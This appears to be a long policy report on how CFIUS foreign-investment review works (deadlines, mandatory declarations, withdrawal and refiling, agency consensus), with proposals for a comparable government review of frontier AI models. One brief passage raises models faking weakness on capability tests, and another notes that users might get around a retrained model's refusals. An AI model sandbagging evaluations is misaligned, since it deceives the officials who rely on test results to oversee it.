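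Three funding lapses affected notices filed in 2025. The first, from 1 October to 12 November 2025, closed agencies across the government for 43 days. The second, from 31 January to 3 February 2026, affected Treasury and several other CFIUS members. The third, from 14 February to 30 April 2026, affected only parts of the Department of Homeland Security, one of the nine members, but CFIUS reports that it also paused the deadlines for all cases. The three lapses paused the deadlines for more than 120 days in total, as long as the whole process is supposed to take.

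If CFIUS had accepted Norrvik's notice on Monday 15 September 2025, the review should have ended at the end of October. The first lapse would have delayed that to the second week of December, but the official statistics would still have recorded the review as 45 days. Clifford Chance's *CFIUS Annual Report 2025 Key Takeaways* (2026) also points out that the published times measure how long the statutory clock ran, not how long companies waited. The lapses also delayed CFIUS in accepting new filings, which it must do before the clock starts.

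CFIUS reports that it cleared 67% of covered transactions in 2025 in the first stage, which is 30 days for a declaration and the first 45 days for a notice. But it cleared only 92 declarations and at most 90 notices in that stage, or at most 52% of the year's 347 filings. The 67% presumably counts each deal once, even if the companies filed it two or three times. That is reasonable, but it makes the process look faster than a count of filings would.

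### The rise in extensions

When the current regulations came out, ArentFox Schiff's *CFIUS 2.0* predicted that extensions would be rare, and for several years they were. CFIUS extended no investigations in 2018 or 2019, according to *CFIUS Releases 2019 Annual Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. The committee extended one in 2023, two in 2024 and eight in 2025.

Law firms disagree about the reason for the eight extensions. Latham & Watkins takes them as a sign that more deals are too difficult to resolve in the normal 90 days. *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a Wiley commentary, links them to time pressure from the funding lapses. Clifford Chance also suggests that CFIUS may have needed the time to work through its backlog.

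A shutdown could leave officials short of time even though tolling restores every day lost in each case. When the government reopened in November, officials had to resume all pending cases on the same day, with new filings waiting behind them.

Some evidence also supports Latham's explanation. The share of notices that companies withdrew and refiled, often to get more time for negotiation, rose from 18% in 2023 to 20% in 2024, before any of the three lapses, and then to 25% in 2025. Both explanations may be partly right, and eight cases are too few to separate them. If the number of extensions falls in a year without a long shutdown, the backlog will look like the main cause.

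Even in 2025, CFIUS extended only 7% of its investigations. This is a fairly good record for such a loosely defined exception, and it suggests that requiring a senior signature discourages casual use. The record is less impressive given that officials can also get up to 90 more days through refiling.

### What the clock would give an AI developer

The main benefit of a fixed clock would be that a developer could work out the date by which officials should answer. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had such a date in June. With one, both companies could have planned their launches, computing capacity and contracts around it.

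The stages would also force officials to take positions, which the June 2026 order does not do. If AI review copied CFIUS's procedure, an agency that wanted to hold a model beyond day 45 would have to tell the other agencies that the model threatened national security. By day 90, or day 105 with an extension, the agencies would have to clear the model or refer the decision to the President, who would have to announce it. Officials could not simply leave a request in place and deny that it was an order.

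A CFIUS-style clock probably wouldn't make AI reviews faster. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days and the preview of GPT-5.6 lasted 13, both much shorter than CFIUS's 45-day first stage. If officials reviewing models behaved like CFIUS officials, even a harmless model would wait the full 45 days. Congress could offer a shorter stage for models that closely resemble ones already cleared, much like CFIUS's 30-day declaration process for simple deals. But about a third of declarations in 2025 did not end in clearance, so some developers would spend 30 days in the shorter stage without being cleared.

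If the agency missed its deadline, the developer would still not have permission to release its model unless Congress departed from Section 721 and made approval automatic. Automatic approval would be tolerable for a hosted model, which the developer could still withdraw if testers found a serious problem on day 50, but much riskier for an open-weight model. Congress could reasonably choose different defaults for the two.

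A shutdown would be a problem under either default if the law included CFIUS's tolling rule, which stops the clock during a lapse in appropriations. A 43-day lapse like the one in 2025 would delay American developers while foreign competitors kept releasing models. Without tolling, the deadline could pass while the testers were furloughed. Charging developers a fee would not by itself solve this, since CFIUS collects filing fees and its clock still stops. Congress would have to ensure that reviewers could keep working during a lapse.

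Besides setting a deadline for the government, AI review rules would need to specify what the developer may do in the meantime. A 45-day review would protect the public very little if the company could publish the weights on day 10.

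## Who must file and who must wait

For most foreign investments, companies do not have to file with CFIUS, and if they file voluntarily, no general rule makes them wait for the answer before closing the deal. Norrvik could submit its notice on a Monday and take over Harlow Gauge the next day. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that companies can in theory close a deal first and file afterwards, unless the filing is mandatory, though it usually makes sense to get approval first.

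### Closing at the buyer's own risk

Companies that wait do so mostly out of self-interest. If Norrvik closed early and CFIUS then objected, Norrvik might have to sell Harlow in a hurry, to buyers who knew it had no choice, and Harlow's former owners would already have their money. Wilson Sonsini also warns that CFIUS is more likely to seek a drastic remedy, such as a forced sale, if a deal closed without a filing.

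CFIUS can order companies to wait, but only case by case. *The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018* allows it to suspend a risky pending deal during a review or investigation. If the companies have already closed the deal, CFIUS can impose interim conditions until it finishes its work or the President acts. For example, it might bar Norrvik's staff from seeing Harlow's shipyard orders in the meantime. It must base either step on an analysis of that deal's threat, vulnerability and consequences, so it can't routinely suspend every deal. CFIUS reports measures against interim risk for only two of the 207 notices filed in 2025.

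Letting deals close before review works fairly well for ordinary purchases, because the government can later force the buyer to sell. It works badly for information such as Grindr's user data, which a buyer can copy before it has to sell. A mandatory wait is therefore most useful for deals that give foreigners access to sensitive technology, and FIRRMA introduced one for some of these deals.

### The two mandatory declarations

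Congress requires a declaration when a foreign investor acquires a substantial interest in a US business in one of FIRRMA's sensitive areas (critical technologies, critical infrastructure or personal data) and a foreign government has a substantial interest in that investor. Congress left CFIUS to define "substantial", but excluded voting interests below 10%. CFIUS can waive the requirement for an investor that has cooperated in the past and can show that no government directs its investments. It granted no waivers in 2025.

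Congress let CFIUS decide whether to require declarations for deals involving critical technologies, and let it define by regulation which of those deals to cover. This was probably wise, since CFIUS replaced its first test for which deals were covered within two years.

CFIUS does not keep its own list of critical technologies. The definition in eCFR's *Critical technologies* (the eCFR is the government's online edition of federal regulations) borrows from lists that other agencies maintain. It includes:

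- weapons and military services on the US Munitions List
- some of the items on the Commerce Control List, which covers many goods with both civilian and military uses
- nuclear facilities, equipment and materials
- certain dangerous pathogens and toxins
- emerging and foundational technologies under export control.

An emerging technology, however dangerous, counts as a critical technology only once the government has put it under export control.

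### From industry codes to export licences

The first test for critical technologies came in a pilot programme that began on 10 November 2018, less than three months after FIRRMA became law. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Determination and Temporary Provisions Pertaining to a Pilot Program* (2018) gives two reasons for acting quickly: some foreign investors were able and willing to buy stakes to influence decisions about critical technologies or get information about them, and technology in some industries was changing rapidly. Treasury put the rule into effect without considering public comments first, because a delay would have given hostile investors time to buy. It exempted no country, partly because some investors were using entities in other countries to obscure the concerns they raised.

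The pilot covered only US businesses that made or developed a critical technology and either used it in one of 27 listed industries or designed it specifically for one, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Fact Sheet* (2018). Treasury identified the industries by their North American Industry Classification System codes, which sort businesses by what they do.

Industry codes are easy to look up, but they don't describe the buyer. A Canadian fund and a Russian one would have had the same duty to file for the same stake. The codes could also exempt deals involving important technology. In one example from the regulations, a company makes a critical technology as an off-the-shelf product for businesses in various industries, some of them on the list. A foreign investor buys 4% of the company and the right to observe board meetings. The investor does not have to file, because the company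 did not design the technology specifically for a listed industry.

The industry test remained in force after the pilot ended in February 2020, but only until 15 October of that year. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) replaced it with a test of whether the US business would need government authorization to export its critical technology to the investor, or to certain people who own part of the investor. The duty to file now varies with the investor, since the same product may need a licence for one country and not for another. The new test also lets CFIUS use export officials' existing judgements about which countries can have which items.

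Under the current rule, eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, the companies must determine whether exporting the technology to the investor would require a licence, even if they don't plan to export anything. They must treat the investor as the end user and ignore most exceptions to the licence requirement. The test uses a company's principal place of business or an individual's nationality. The companies must also check anyone who holds at least 25% of the votes in the investor. One commenter asked Treasury to raise that threshold to 50%, but Treasury refused because smaller holders could still have significant influence over the US business.

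### Norrvik's purchase under the current test

Harlow makes ordinary gauges, so Norrvik has had no duty to file. Suppose Harlow also makes a specialised pressure sensor, which is on the Commerce Control List for nuclear non-proliferation reasons. Harlow can send the sensor to Sweden without a licence but needs one to send it to Country G, a name taken from a very similar example in the regulations. A citizen of Country G owns 25% of Norrvik's voting shares.

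Norrvik's lawyers would first establish that the sensor was a critical technology when the companies signed their contract. They would then check Norrvik, which would control Harlow directly, and find that Harlow needed no licence to export the sensor to Sweden. But they would also have to check the shareholder, who is at the 25% threshold, and Harlow would need a licence to export the sensor to Country G. Unless an exemption applies, the companies must therefore file, even though the shareholder is not buying anything and may never see a sensor. If the shareholder had owned 24%, that stake alone would not have triggered the duty to file.

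The signing date matters because export rules can change while a deal is pending. Treasury had expected to apply the test at closing, but a commenter pointed out that companies might then find partway through a deal that they had to file. The final rule fixes the status of the technology at an early date, such as the signing of a binding agreement. If the government added one of Harlow's ordinary gauges to the Munitions List a week after signing, that would not create a duty to file. CFIUS could still review the purchase, as it can review other covered transactions that nobody has filed.

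Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom need not file under the technology test when they buy control of a company. CFIUS made these countries eligible partly because they share intelligence with the United States. Funds under exclusively American management can also be exempt, as can purchases of certain airlines and investments through companies that already operate under a government security agreement.

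A few export licence exceptions also remove the duty to file. The encryption exception is an interesting model for AI because it relies partly on companies to classify their own products. Self-classification is enough for some products, but for others the company must send a classification request to the Commerce Department and wait 30 days before the exemption applies.

### The 30-day wait and the penalty

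Companies with a duty to file must submit a declaration or, if they choose, a full notice at least 30 days before they complete the deal. The pilot had required 45 days, the most that FIRRMA allows. Companies can close before the 30 days are up if CFIUS clears the deal or tells them that it cannot reach a conclusion from the declaration.

A mandatory filing therefore requires companies to file and wait, but not to get approval. Under the rule as worded in the eCFR, companies that chose a full notice could close 30 days after submitting it, with at least two weeks of the 45-day review remaining, unless CFIUS suspended the deal. Companies that instead filed a declaration at the last permitted moment could be free to close about a week before CFIUS had to answer. Their 30 days run from submission, but in 2025 CFIUS took an average of 6.87 days to accept a complete declaration and start its own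 30-day assessment.

If CFIUS rejects a filing or lets the companies withdraw it, they cannot close the deal until 30 days after they resubmit the filing, unless the staff chairperson approves an earlier closing in writing.

The maximum penalty for failing to file is $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, according to Davis Polk's *Treasury finalizes rule expanding CFIUS monitoring and enforcement authority*. The fixed amount was $250,000 until 26 December 2024, when a new U.S. Treasury Department rule took effect. The increase matters most for small deals. A foreign fund that put $1 million into a start-up without a required filing could now be fined up to $5 million, five times its investment.

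CFIUS has used this power sparingly. It made two formal findings of missed mandatory filings in 2025, up from one in 2024, according to Fenwick's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*. A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* adds that CFIUS does not appear to have fined anyone for missing these filings, and that some companies reported their own possible failures to file.

### How the declarations turned out

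Companies filed 140 declarations in 2025 and identified 51 of them as mandatory. The other 89, almost two thirds, came from companies that did not have to file but presumably wanted a quick clearance.

The year's 92 clearances, 36 requests for a notice and 11 inconclusive answers include both mandatory and voluntary declarations, so they are poor evidence of whether the triggers identify riskier deals. The figure of 51 also leaves out companies that met the filing requirement with a full notice.

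In 2018 and 2019, when only a limited range of deals could use the short-form declaration, CFIUS received 114 declarations and cleared 37 (32%). In another 44 cases (39%), it told the companies that it could not reach a conclusion. From 2020 to 2025, it cleared 69% of declarations and left only 8% without a conclusion.

The export-control test explains only part of this improvement. In February 2020 CFIUS opened the short form to any covered transaction, which must have brought in many easy cases from companies that expected to be cleared. Officials and lawyers also had more practice by then. An agency that introduced a short filing for AI models should probably expect many inconclusive answers in its first year or two.

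### Choosing a trigger for AI models

A mandatory AI review would depend on developers recognising that it applied to them, and it would be hard to justify penalising those who couldn't. The trigger should therefore be something developers can check before release. It should also identify the dangerous models, and it is hard to find one measure that does both.

Developer revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold would spare small firms the cost of filing. But like the pilot's industry codes, revenue describes the company and gives little information about the product. A start-up with hardly any income could release a model close to the frontier without filing, while a large company would have to file for a model that only sorted photographs. Revenue would be more useful for setting penalties, because a model release has no price to base a fine on, whereas CFIUS can use the value of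 the deal.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The developer can estimate it before training starts, and officials can check the estimate against hardware records. A compute threshold would be clear, like Treasury's 25% ownership threshold. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models each year. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold, or train a small model on the answers of a large one. In 2018, Treasury was worried about investors who structured their deals to hide a problem, and AI developers would have similar incentives.

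An export-control listing would be a poor trigger for reviewing public AI releases, although CFIUS itself moved to an export test. That test works for CFIUS because every deal has a particular investor, whereas anyone can download published weights, including citizens of Country G. If even one country needed a licence, every public release of a listed model would trigger a review. The test would no longer distinguish between recipients, which was its main advantage over industry codes. It would make more sense for a limited preview, where officials could check each partner's nationality and ownership.

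Export officials would also have to decide which models to list, and would probably define them by compute or capability. A listing could also require developers to get a licence to serve foreign users, and that requirement led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June.

Measured capability is the closest of the four to the actual danger. Officials worried about models that can break into computer networks can test whether a model is able to. But nobody can run the test until at least an early version of the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. A model that fails an attack alone may succeed with better software tools or a hundred more attempts, so two competent teams could put the same model on different sides of the threshold.

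A sensible law would probably use a fairly low compute threshold to decide who must send in a short filing, then capability tests to decide which of those models need a full review. CFIUS declarations already work somewhat like this. In 2025, about a quarter of them led to a request for a full notice. The drawback is that many harmless models would need a short filing, but this seems acceptable if officials can answer most of these filings quickly, which CFIUS could not do at first.

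### Secret and outdated triggers

The classified benchmark in the June 2026 order can work in a voluntary scheme where officials tell the developer the result. It would be unfair as the only trigger for a mandatory filing, because a developer could be fined for exceeding a threshold it had no way of knowing.

If the benchmark stays secret, the duty to undergo a full review should begin when officials notify the developer. Officials would need a public rule, such as a compute threshold, for which models developers must submit for testing, and a deadline for telling developers the result. Without that deadline, a developer could wait indefinitely to learn whether its model will face a 45-day review.

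If officials followed Tillipman's distinction, keeping the tests secret but making the standard public, a developer could run its own tests and make a reasonable guess, months before launch, about whether the standard covered its model. This might help a developer trying to keep its model just short of the standard, but a model that really was weaker at cyberattacks would be a good result. Faking weakness on the test would be a problem whether or not the standard was public.

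A public trigger can go out of date. CFIUS partly avoids this by using other agencies' lists. When export officials add a technology that fits CFIUS's definition, it becomes a critical technology for later deals without a new Treasury rule. But in August 2026, two of the six examples in the eCFR still referred to the list of industries that Treasury had removed in 2020. Lawyers can cope with those examples, but an outdated compute threshold would exempt models that officials ought to see.

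Congress could leave the filing threshold to regulation, as it did with the technology test in FIRRMA, and make the threshold expire unless officials renewed it. FIRRMA limited CFIUS's pilot programmes to 570 days after its enactment, which forced Treasury to revisit the subject, but even 570 days may be too long for an AI threshold.

Frequent updates would bring back the problem of rules that change halfway through, because training a frontier model can take months and officials might lower the compute threshold during a run. Treasury's solution would carry over reasonably well. The law could apply the threshold in force when training began and still let officials call in a model that fell below it. The developer would face no penalty for not filing, but would have no safe harbor either. Freezing a capability standard this way would make less sense, because a newly discovered danger is a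 good reason to look at a model again.

### What a developer could do while it waited

CFIUS's approach to waiting suits hosted models better than open-weight ones. A developer could launch a hosted model at its own risk, knowing that officials might restrict it or make the company withdraw it. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 worked rather like CFIUS's interim conditions, which have a legal basis and end when the case does, but the preview rested on an informal request and had no fixed end.

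For open-weight models, the law would have to prohibit publication until the review was over, not just for the first 30 days.

Relying entirely on interim orders would be risky, even for hosted models. CFIUS must analyse a deal's risk before it can suspend the deal, and it can often start with what intelligence agencies already know about the buyer. Officials may know very little about a new AI model until they have tested it, so they would have no basis for an order in the first days. A short automatic wait for models above the threshold would give them time to find out whether an order was needed.

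## Time outside the clock: consultation before filing and withdraw-and-refile

A CFIUS case can last much longer than the statutory time limits. The clock starts only when CFIUS accepts a complete notice, and companies can restart it by withdrawing the notice and filing again.

### Draft notices

CFIUS encourages companies to consult it before they file and, where appropriate, to send a draft of the notice. They should do so at least five business days before the formal filing, according to the rule as reproduced on FindLaw, a legal reference site. Officials read the draft and can ask the companies to add information. Drafts have the same legal confidentiality as formal notices, so Norrvik could consult CFIUS before announcing its plan to buy Harlow Gauge.

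CFIUS must comment on a draft notice, and comment on or accept a formal notice, within 10 business days of receiving it, but only if the companies stipulate that the deal is a covered transaction. Norrvik is buying all of Harlow, so it would lose nothing by conceding this. An investor taking a small stake might want to keep the argument that CFIUS has no jurisdiction, but then it could not insist on an answer within 10 business days.

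Even with the stipulation, officials can easily meet the deadline, because they only have to comment on a draft and the rule doesn't limit the number of rounds of comments. Norrvik could send three drafts, get questions about each within 10 business days, and still be waiting for the 45-day review to begin.

In 2025 CFIUS took an average of 5.35 business days to comment on drafts, with or without a stipulation, and 3.44 business days to accept a formal notice. Both averages were well below 10 business days, the level above which CFIUS must explain the delay to Congress.

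But the averages cover only the time officials took to respond, not the time companies spent preparing drafts and answering comments. If a company sends two drafts, the average presumably includes two short waits, not the whole period from the first draft to the formal notice. CFIUS also subtracts days lost to funding lapses, so the 43-day shutdown in autumn 2025 would not have raised the average, even if drafts sat unread throughout it.

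### The Known Investor programme

CFIUS is also trying to gather information about investors before a particular deal exists. In February 2025 President Trump called for a fast track for investors from allied and partner countries, and in May Treasury announced the Known Investor Program. Participating investors answer a questionnaire that asks for more than their share of an ordinary filing. It covers their owners, directors, investment decisions, security policies and links to countries the administration lists as adversaries. When they later file a deal, officials should already have most of the information they need about the buyer.

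Treasury has been testing the questionnaire on a sample of frequent filers. The full programme is expected to begin in 2027 (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says*).

The Treasury Department's *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) proposes demanding conditions. An investor would need to have submitted at least three separate deals in the past three years and expect to submit another within twelve months. It could not have its headquarters in an adversary country, and an adversary government could not own more than 10% of it. Norrvik would fail the first condition because it has never filed.

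The benefits of taking part are less clear. Participants aren't guaranteed any particular outcome, and CFIUS states that the programme will not change the Section 721 process, so a known investor would still face a 45-day review. Reviews usually last as long as the law allows, so better-informed officials might not finish any sooner, though they might send fewer cases to investigation. Treasury asked the public which benefits participants should get, so it had apparently not decided.

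The programme also covers only the buyer. Officials can study Norrvik's shareholders a year ahead, but they can't study Harlow's work for the shipyard until they know that Norrvik wants to buy Harlow. Some of the time saved after filing will be time that investors and officials spent before filing, and the published processing times will not include it.

### How companies restart the clock

Suppose it is day 80 of Norrvik's case. Officials have told the company that they are worried about one of its shareholders, and have proposed terms for a mitigation agreement. Norrvik's board wants to negotiate, but the ten days left are not enough.

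Norrvik can ask to withdraw the notice by writing to the staff chairperson with its reasons. The committee must approve the request, although under the rule in FindLaw's *Withdrawal of notices* such requests "will ordinarily be granted". The staff chairperson can set a time frame for refiling, track what the companies do in the meantime and impose interim protections. For example, Norrvik's engineers might have to stay out of Harlow's factory until the new filing.

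The refiled notice legally counts as a new one. Once the staff chairperson accepts it, every stage becomes available again, from the 45-day review to the President's decision. The rule sets no limit on how often companies can withdraw and refile a notice.

Officials keep what they learned in the first round, however, including the intelligence analysis of the buyer, so the second round may mostly continue the same negotiation.

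Both sides have good reasons to prefer refiling to a refusal. If Norrvik let the investigation run out, it might have to accept terms it had hardly discussed, abandon the purchase or wait for the President's decision. The President must announce that decision, whereas CFIUS must normally keep even the existence of a filing confidential. Refiling gives officials up to 90 more days, while an extension gives them 15 and requires someone to certify that the circumstances are extraordinary.

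The companies ask to withdraw and refile, but they may not have much choice. CFIUS reports that in most of the 2025 withdrawals, it had already told the companies that their deal posed a national security risk. Without more time to address that risk, they could have lost the deal.

### How often companies withdraw

Companies withdrew 61 of the 207 notices filed in 2025, 58 of them after an investigation had begun. They refiled 51, including 14 in 2026, and abandoned the other ten deals. In seven of those ten, CFIUS could not find terms that would resolve the risk, or the companies rejected the terms it proposed. The other three ended for commercial reasons.

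CFIUS investigated 114 notices that year, so about half of its investigations ended with a withdrawal. For officials and companies in a difficult case, withdrawal is therefore a normal event. The share of all notices that companies withdraw has varied a lot since 2016:

| Year | Notices | Withdrawn in review | Withdrawn in investigation | Share withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 172 | 6 | 21 | 16% |
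| 2017 | 237 | 4 | 70 | 31% |
| 2018 | 229 | 2 | 64 | 29% |
| 2019 | 231 | 0 | 30 | 13% |
| 2020 | 187 | 1 | 28 | 16% |
| 2021 | 272 | 2 | 72 | 27% |
| 2022 | 286 | 1 | 87 | 31% |
| 2023 | 233 | 0 | 57 | 24% |
| 2024 | 209 | 0 | 49 | 23% |
| 2025 | 207 | 3 | 58 | 29% |

These figures include abandoned deals as well as refiled ones. The share of notices withdrawn fell by more than half in 2019, the first full year of the 45-day review, but was back up to 31% by 2022. If the longer review reduced the need for refiling, the effect didn't last.

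The share also rose in 2017, 2021 and 2025, each the first year of a new administration. This may be partly because new presidents take time to fill senior posts. Freshfields, a law firm, thinks the change of administration and the long shutdown likely led companies to refile more often in 2025. Neither explains the peak in 2022, so staffing can't be the only cause.

Refiling also seems to be more common for some buyers than others. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but investors from Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada led when CFIUS counted each deal once. The law firm Pillsbury infers in its commentary, *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, that Chinese buyers go through more rounds.

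### The length of a case refiled once

Norrvik's case might last almost seven months if it used both rounds in full. The table below uses CFIUS's 2025 averages for comments and acceptance, converted to calendar days. It assumes the companies take a week to answer comments on one draft and refile on the day they withdraw.

| Step | Calendar days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| CFIUS comments on the draft | 7 | 7 |
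| The companies revise it and file | 7 | 14 |
| CFIUS accepts the notice | 5 | 19 |
| First review and investigation | 90 | 109 |
| CFIUS accepts the refiled notice | 5 | 114 |
| Second review and investigation | 90 | 204 |

The total would be 159 days if CFIUS cleared the deal at the end of the second review, and 249 days if it used an extension in both rounds and then sent the case to the President.

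None of these totals would appear in the official statistics. CFIUS counts notices and does not adjust for deals that companies filed more than once, so Norrvik's purchase would count as two notices and two investigations.

CFIUS doesn't explain how it treats withdrawn notices when it calculates average processing times. It might count Norrvik's first round as a case that closed after 90 days, or leave it out. Either way, a deal that took 204 days would look like one or two cases of about 90 days. CFIUS is very unlikely to add the two rounds together, because dozens of cases would then probably show well over 100 days, and investigations could hardly have averaged 82.8 days in 2025.

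### Lattice Semiconductor

The sale of Lattice Semiconductor, an American chip company, failed even after three rounds of review. In November 2016 Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, a buyout fund with Chinese backing, agreed to buy Lattice for $1.3 billion. Lattice's programmable chips were used in products such as networking equipment, cameras and smartphones, and reportedly had military uses too.

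The case fell under the older, shorter time limits, which allowed 30 days for a review, 45 for an investigation and 15 for the President's decision. Akin Gump, a law firm that relied on the companies' securities filings, dates the submission of their notice to December 2016. Baker and Roumeliotis, reporting for Reuters in June 2017, give January. The companies may have submitted the notice in December and CFIUS may have accepted it in January.

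The companies refiled in March 2017. *China-backed fund relaunches bid for U.S. chip deal approval* reports that they did so partly because vacancies in senior government posts had slowed the committee. On 9 June they agreed to withdraw and refile again, according to MLex's *Canyon Bridge, Lattice Semiconductor to withdraw, refile Cfius paperwork*. On 1 September Lattice disclosed that CFIUS would recommend prohibiting the sale, and President Trump blocked it on 13 September.

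If the December date is right, the case took more than 250 days, with the third round taking about three months. The statute then allowed 90 days for a single filing, including the President's decision. Under today's limits, three full rounds and a presidential decision would take 285 days, not counting extensions or gaps between filings.

Lattice Semiconductor used the extra time to propose security terms that it called the most comprehensive ever offered for a foreign deal in its industry, but CFIUS still recommended a prohibition. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the offer came close to succeeding or whether officials had doubted from the start that any terms would work. If officials had those doubts, an answer in March would have spared the company half a year of uncertainty.

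### Whether the deadlines are hollow

Simpson Thacher (2017) described Lattice as part of a growing trend towards longer timetables, particularly for Chinese investors. Cooley's *M&A Lessons Learned from the Blocked Chinese Acquisition of Lattice Semiconductor* (2017) warned that both the outcome and the timing of a CFIUS case could be unpredictable. In 2018, FIRRMA lengthened the review but still allowed parties to withdraw and refile. Latham & Watkins judge that timelines in 2025 were the longest and least predictable in the programme's history.

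The deadlines are arguably hollow because officials control most of what happens near the end of an investigation. They can send their terms late, tell the companies that the risk remains unresolved, and wait for a request to withdraw. The companies then appear to have chosen the delay. Congress evidently saw this danger with short-form declarations, because it restricted CFIUS's requests to refile them, but it made no similar rule for notices.

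The argument against a strict limit is that it would block deals that more time could save. Kirkland & Ellis (2026) point out that withdrawals gave CFIUS time to identify possible mitigation measures and companies time to consider them. Without that option, officials who still had doubts on day 90 would probably recommend a prohibition. The Chinese state company ChemChina refiled its $43 billion purchase of Syngenta, a Swiss seed and pesticide maker, and later got approval.

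The 2025 figures give this reply only limited support. Companies refiled 51 notices, but a refiled deal can still fail. CFIUS cleared only 15 of the year's notices with a mitigation agreement, so at most 15 of the 37 notices refiled within the year can have ended that way. The rest may have received unconditional clearance, been withdrawn again or failed. CFIUS must have the final outcomes of refiled deals, but it doesn't publish them as a group.

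The deadlines are still useful because they force officials to act on each filing, even if they only agree to a withdrawal. But the law doesn't guarantee a final answer by any particular date. A company planning a difficult deal should allow for at least two rounds. If its financing expires after four months, it is in a weak position to negotiate terms.

### Consultation before an AI review

If an AI agency copied the CFIUS clock, developers and officials would probably also do a lot of work before the clock started. OpenAI's month of previews with officials before the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 was a kind of pre-filing consultation. Testers could use such a period to learn how the model works, prepare secure computers and adapt their tests. They could do much of this with an early version, though they might have to repeat the important tests on the finished model.

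But an agency with too few testers could also use the pre-filing period to delay reviews, by repeatedly finding a filing incomplete. Requiring officials to comment within 10 days would not prevent this. Congress could instead start the clock once a developer has supplied a fixed list of documents and working access to the model, even if officials have not formally accepted the filing.

A known-developer programme could cover things that change little between models, such as how a company protects its weights, screens its staff and reports incidents. Officials would still have to test each model's abilities. Treasury's proposed condition of three earlier filings would suit AI review poorly, because a start-up releasing its first frontier model would face a slower process than established competitors.

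### When a model changes during review

CFIUS handles changed deals case by case. Under the *Defense Production Act of 1950*, as amended, companies can propose a restructured deal during a review or investigation. If a deal changes materially, CFIUS may reject the notice, or the companies may withdraw it and file a new one. In a 2025 case, CFIUS and the companies agreed on interim measures while officials assessed changes to the deal.

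AI developers would need a clearer rule about which changes restart the clock, because they change their models far more often than companies change deals under CFIUS review, sometimes at the government's request. If every change restarted the clock, a developer that found a flaw on day 40 would have a good reason to wait until after clearance to fix it. But a developer could file a weak early version and substitute a much stronger one on day 44 if changes never restarted the clock.

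A reasonable test for requiring a new filing would be whether officials can still rely on the results they already have. When Anthropic added a new classifier to Fable 5, for example, it changed a safeguard around the model. After a change like that, testers would need to attack the new safeguard, but they could keep their findings about what the underlying model could do. The extra testing might take a few days and should not require a new filing.

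Retraining is harder to classify because it changes the weights. A model retrained to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks could still have the ability to help, and a user might find a way around the refusals. Officials would therefore need to repeat their main tests, perhaps within a fixed supplement of 15 days, the length of CFIUS's extension. Further training that made the model substantially more capable should require a new filing, even if the developer kept the model's name.

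A separate classifier is no reason to clear the release of an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out. Officials would have to judge the weights without it. They should also check that the published file is identical to the one they tested, which takes minutes if they compare the files' digital fingerprints.

Withdrawing and refiling would be reasonable if a developer needed time to fix a dangerous model. Refiling an unchanged model would only give officials more time, and the developer could lose money if competitors overtook the model during a second 90 days. Congress could allow one refiling of an unchanged model and require the agency to publish how long each model waited, from the first draft filing to the final decision.

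## How agencies reach agreement in CFIUS and Team Telecom

CFIUS must meet its deadlines even though its nine members may want different things from the same deal. Officials may spend much of a 90-day review persuading each other. Team Telecom is a committee of security agencies that reviews foreign participation in US telecommunications licences. Its deadlines are longer than those of CFIUS, but it can settle disagreements by a vote.

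### Who does what in a CFIUS case

Treasury runs each review with a co-lead agency. For Norrvik's purchase, the co-lead might be the Defense Department, because Harlow supplies a naval shipyard. A lead agency also monitors any mitigation agreement, so its officials have reason to care whether the terms are workable.

No single agency could do the whole risk analysis. The intelligence agencies have 30 days to assess the threat posed by the buyer, while other officials judge the vulnerability and the consequences. Defense would know what the gauges do at the shipyard, and the Energy Department would know whether Harlow's specialised pressure sensor could help a foreign nuclear programme.

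CFIUS can also bring in outside departments, such as Transportation or Health and Human Services. According to CFIUS, Treasury set up an Office of Research and Analysis in 2025, where scientists, engineers and data specialists study foreign investments. This gives the committee some technical expertise of its own, so it depends less on whichever member agency knows the technology best.

The statute gives the agencies a long list of possible concerns, including domestic production for national defence, critical infrastructure and American technological leadership. The Congressional Research Service notes that a 2022 executive order from President Joe Biden elaborated on the list with factors such as supply chains, cybersecurity and trends across an industry. A longer list probably makes it more likely that at least one agency will find a reason to object.

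CFIUS can seek a mitigation agreement or refer a deal to the President only if its risk analysis justifies doing so. Senior officials must certify the committee's decisions. Only a department head or deputy can exempt a state-controlled buyer or request an extension, but FIRRMA gave the committee's chair some discretion over how far down officials may delegate the signature for ordinary clearances.

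### How one objection lengthens a case

Suppose it is day 40 of Norrvik's review and every agency is satisfied except Energy, which is worried about the pressure sensor. Energy can force an investigation on its own, and Norrvik might then wait until day 90 for an answer it would otherwise have had on day 45.

During the investigation, Energy can ask more questions. If it is still not satisfied on day 85, the other agencies can try to persuade it, negotiate conditions it would accept, or let the companies withdraw and refile. The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* allows companies that withdraw to keep talking informally to CFIUS or any single member, so Norrvik could take its case directly to Energy. A full second round would bring the total to 180 days of review and investigation, four times the length of the original review.

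CFIUS works by consensus, so the other agencies would not normally outvote the Department of Energy. But if the committee stayed divided, the deal would go to the President, and Energy's leaders would have to defend their objection at the White House. This probably discourages weak objections, but only near the end of a case, because an official who asks on day 60 for another week to get answers doesn't have to justify the request to the President.

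### Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel

The best-known deadlock in CFIUS concerned the Japanese company Nippon Steel's December 2023 agreement to buy U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion, including debt. The companies filed a notice with CFIUS, but the deal was already a political issue. The steelworkers' union opposed it, and U.S. Steel is based in Pennsylvania, a closely contested state in the 2024 presidential election. In March 2024 Biden said publicly that U.S. Steel should remain American-owned.

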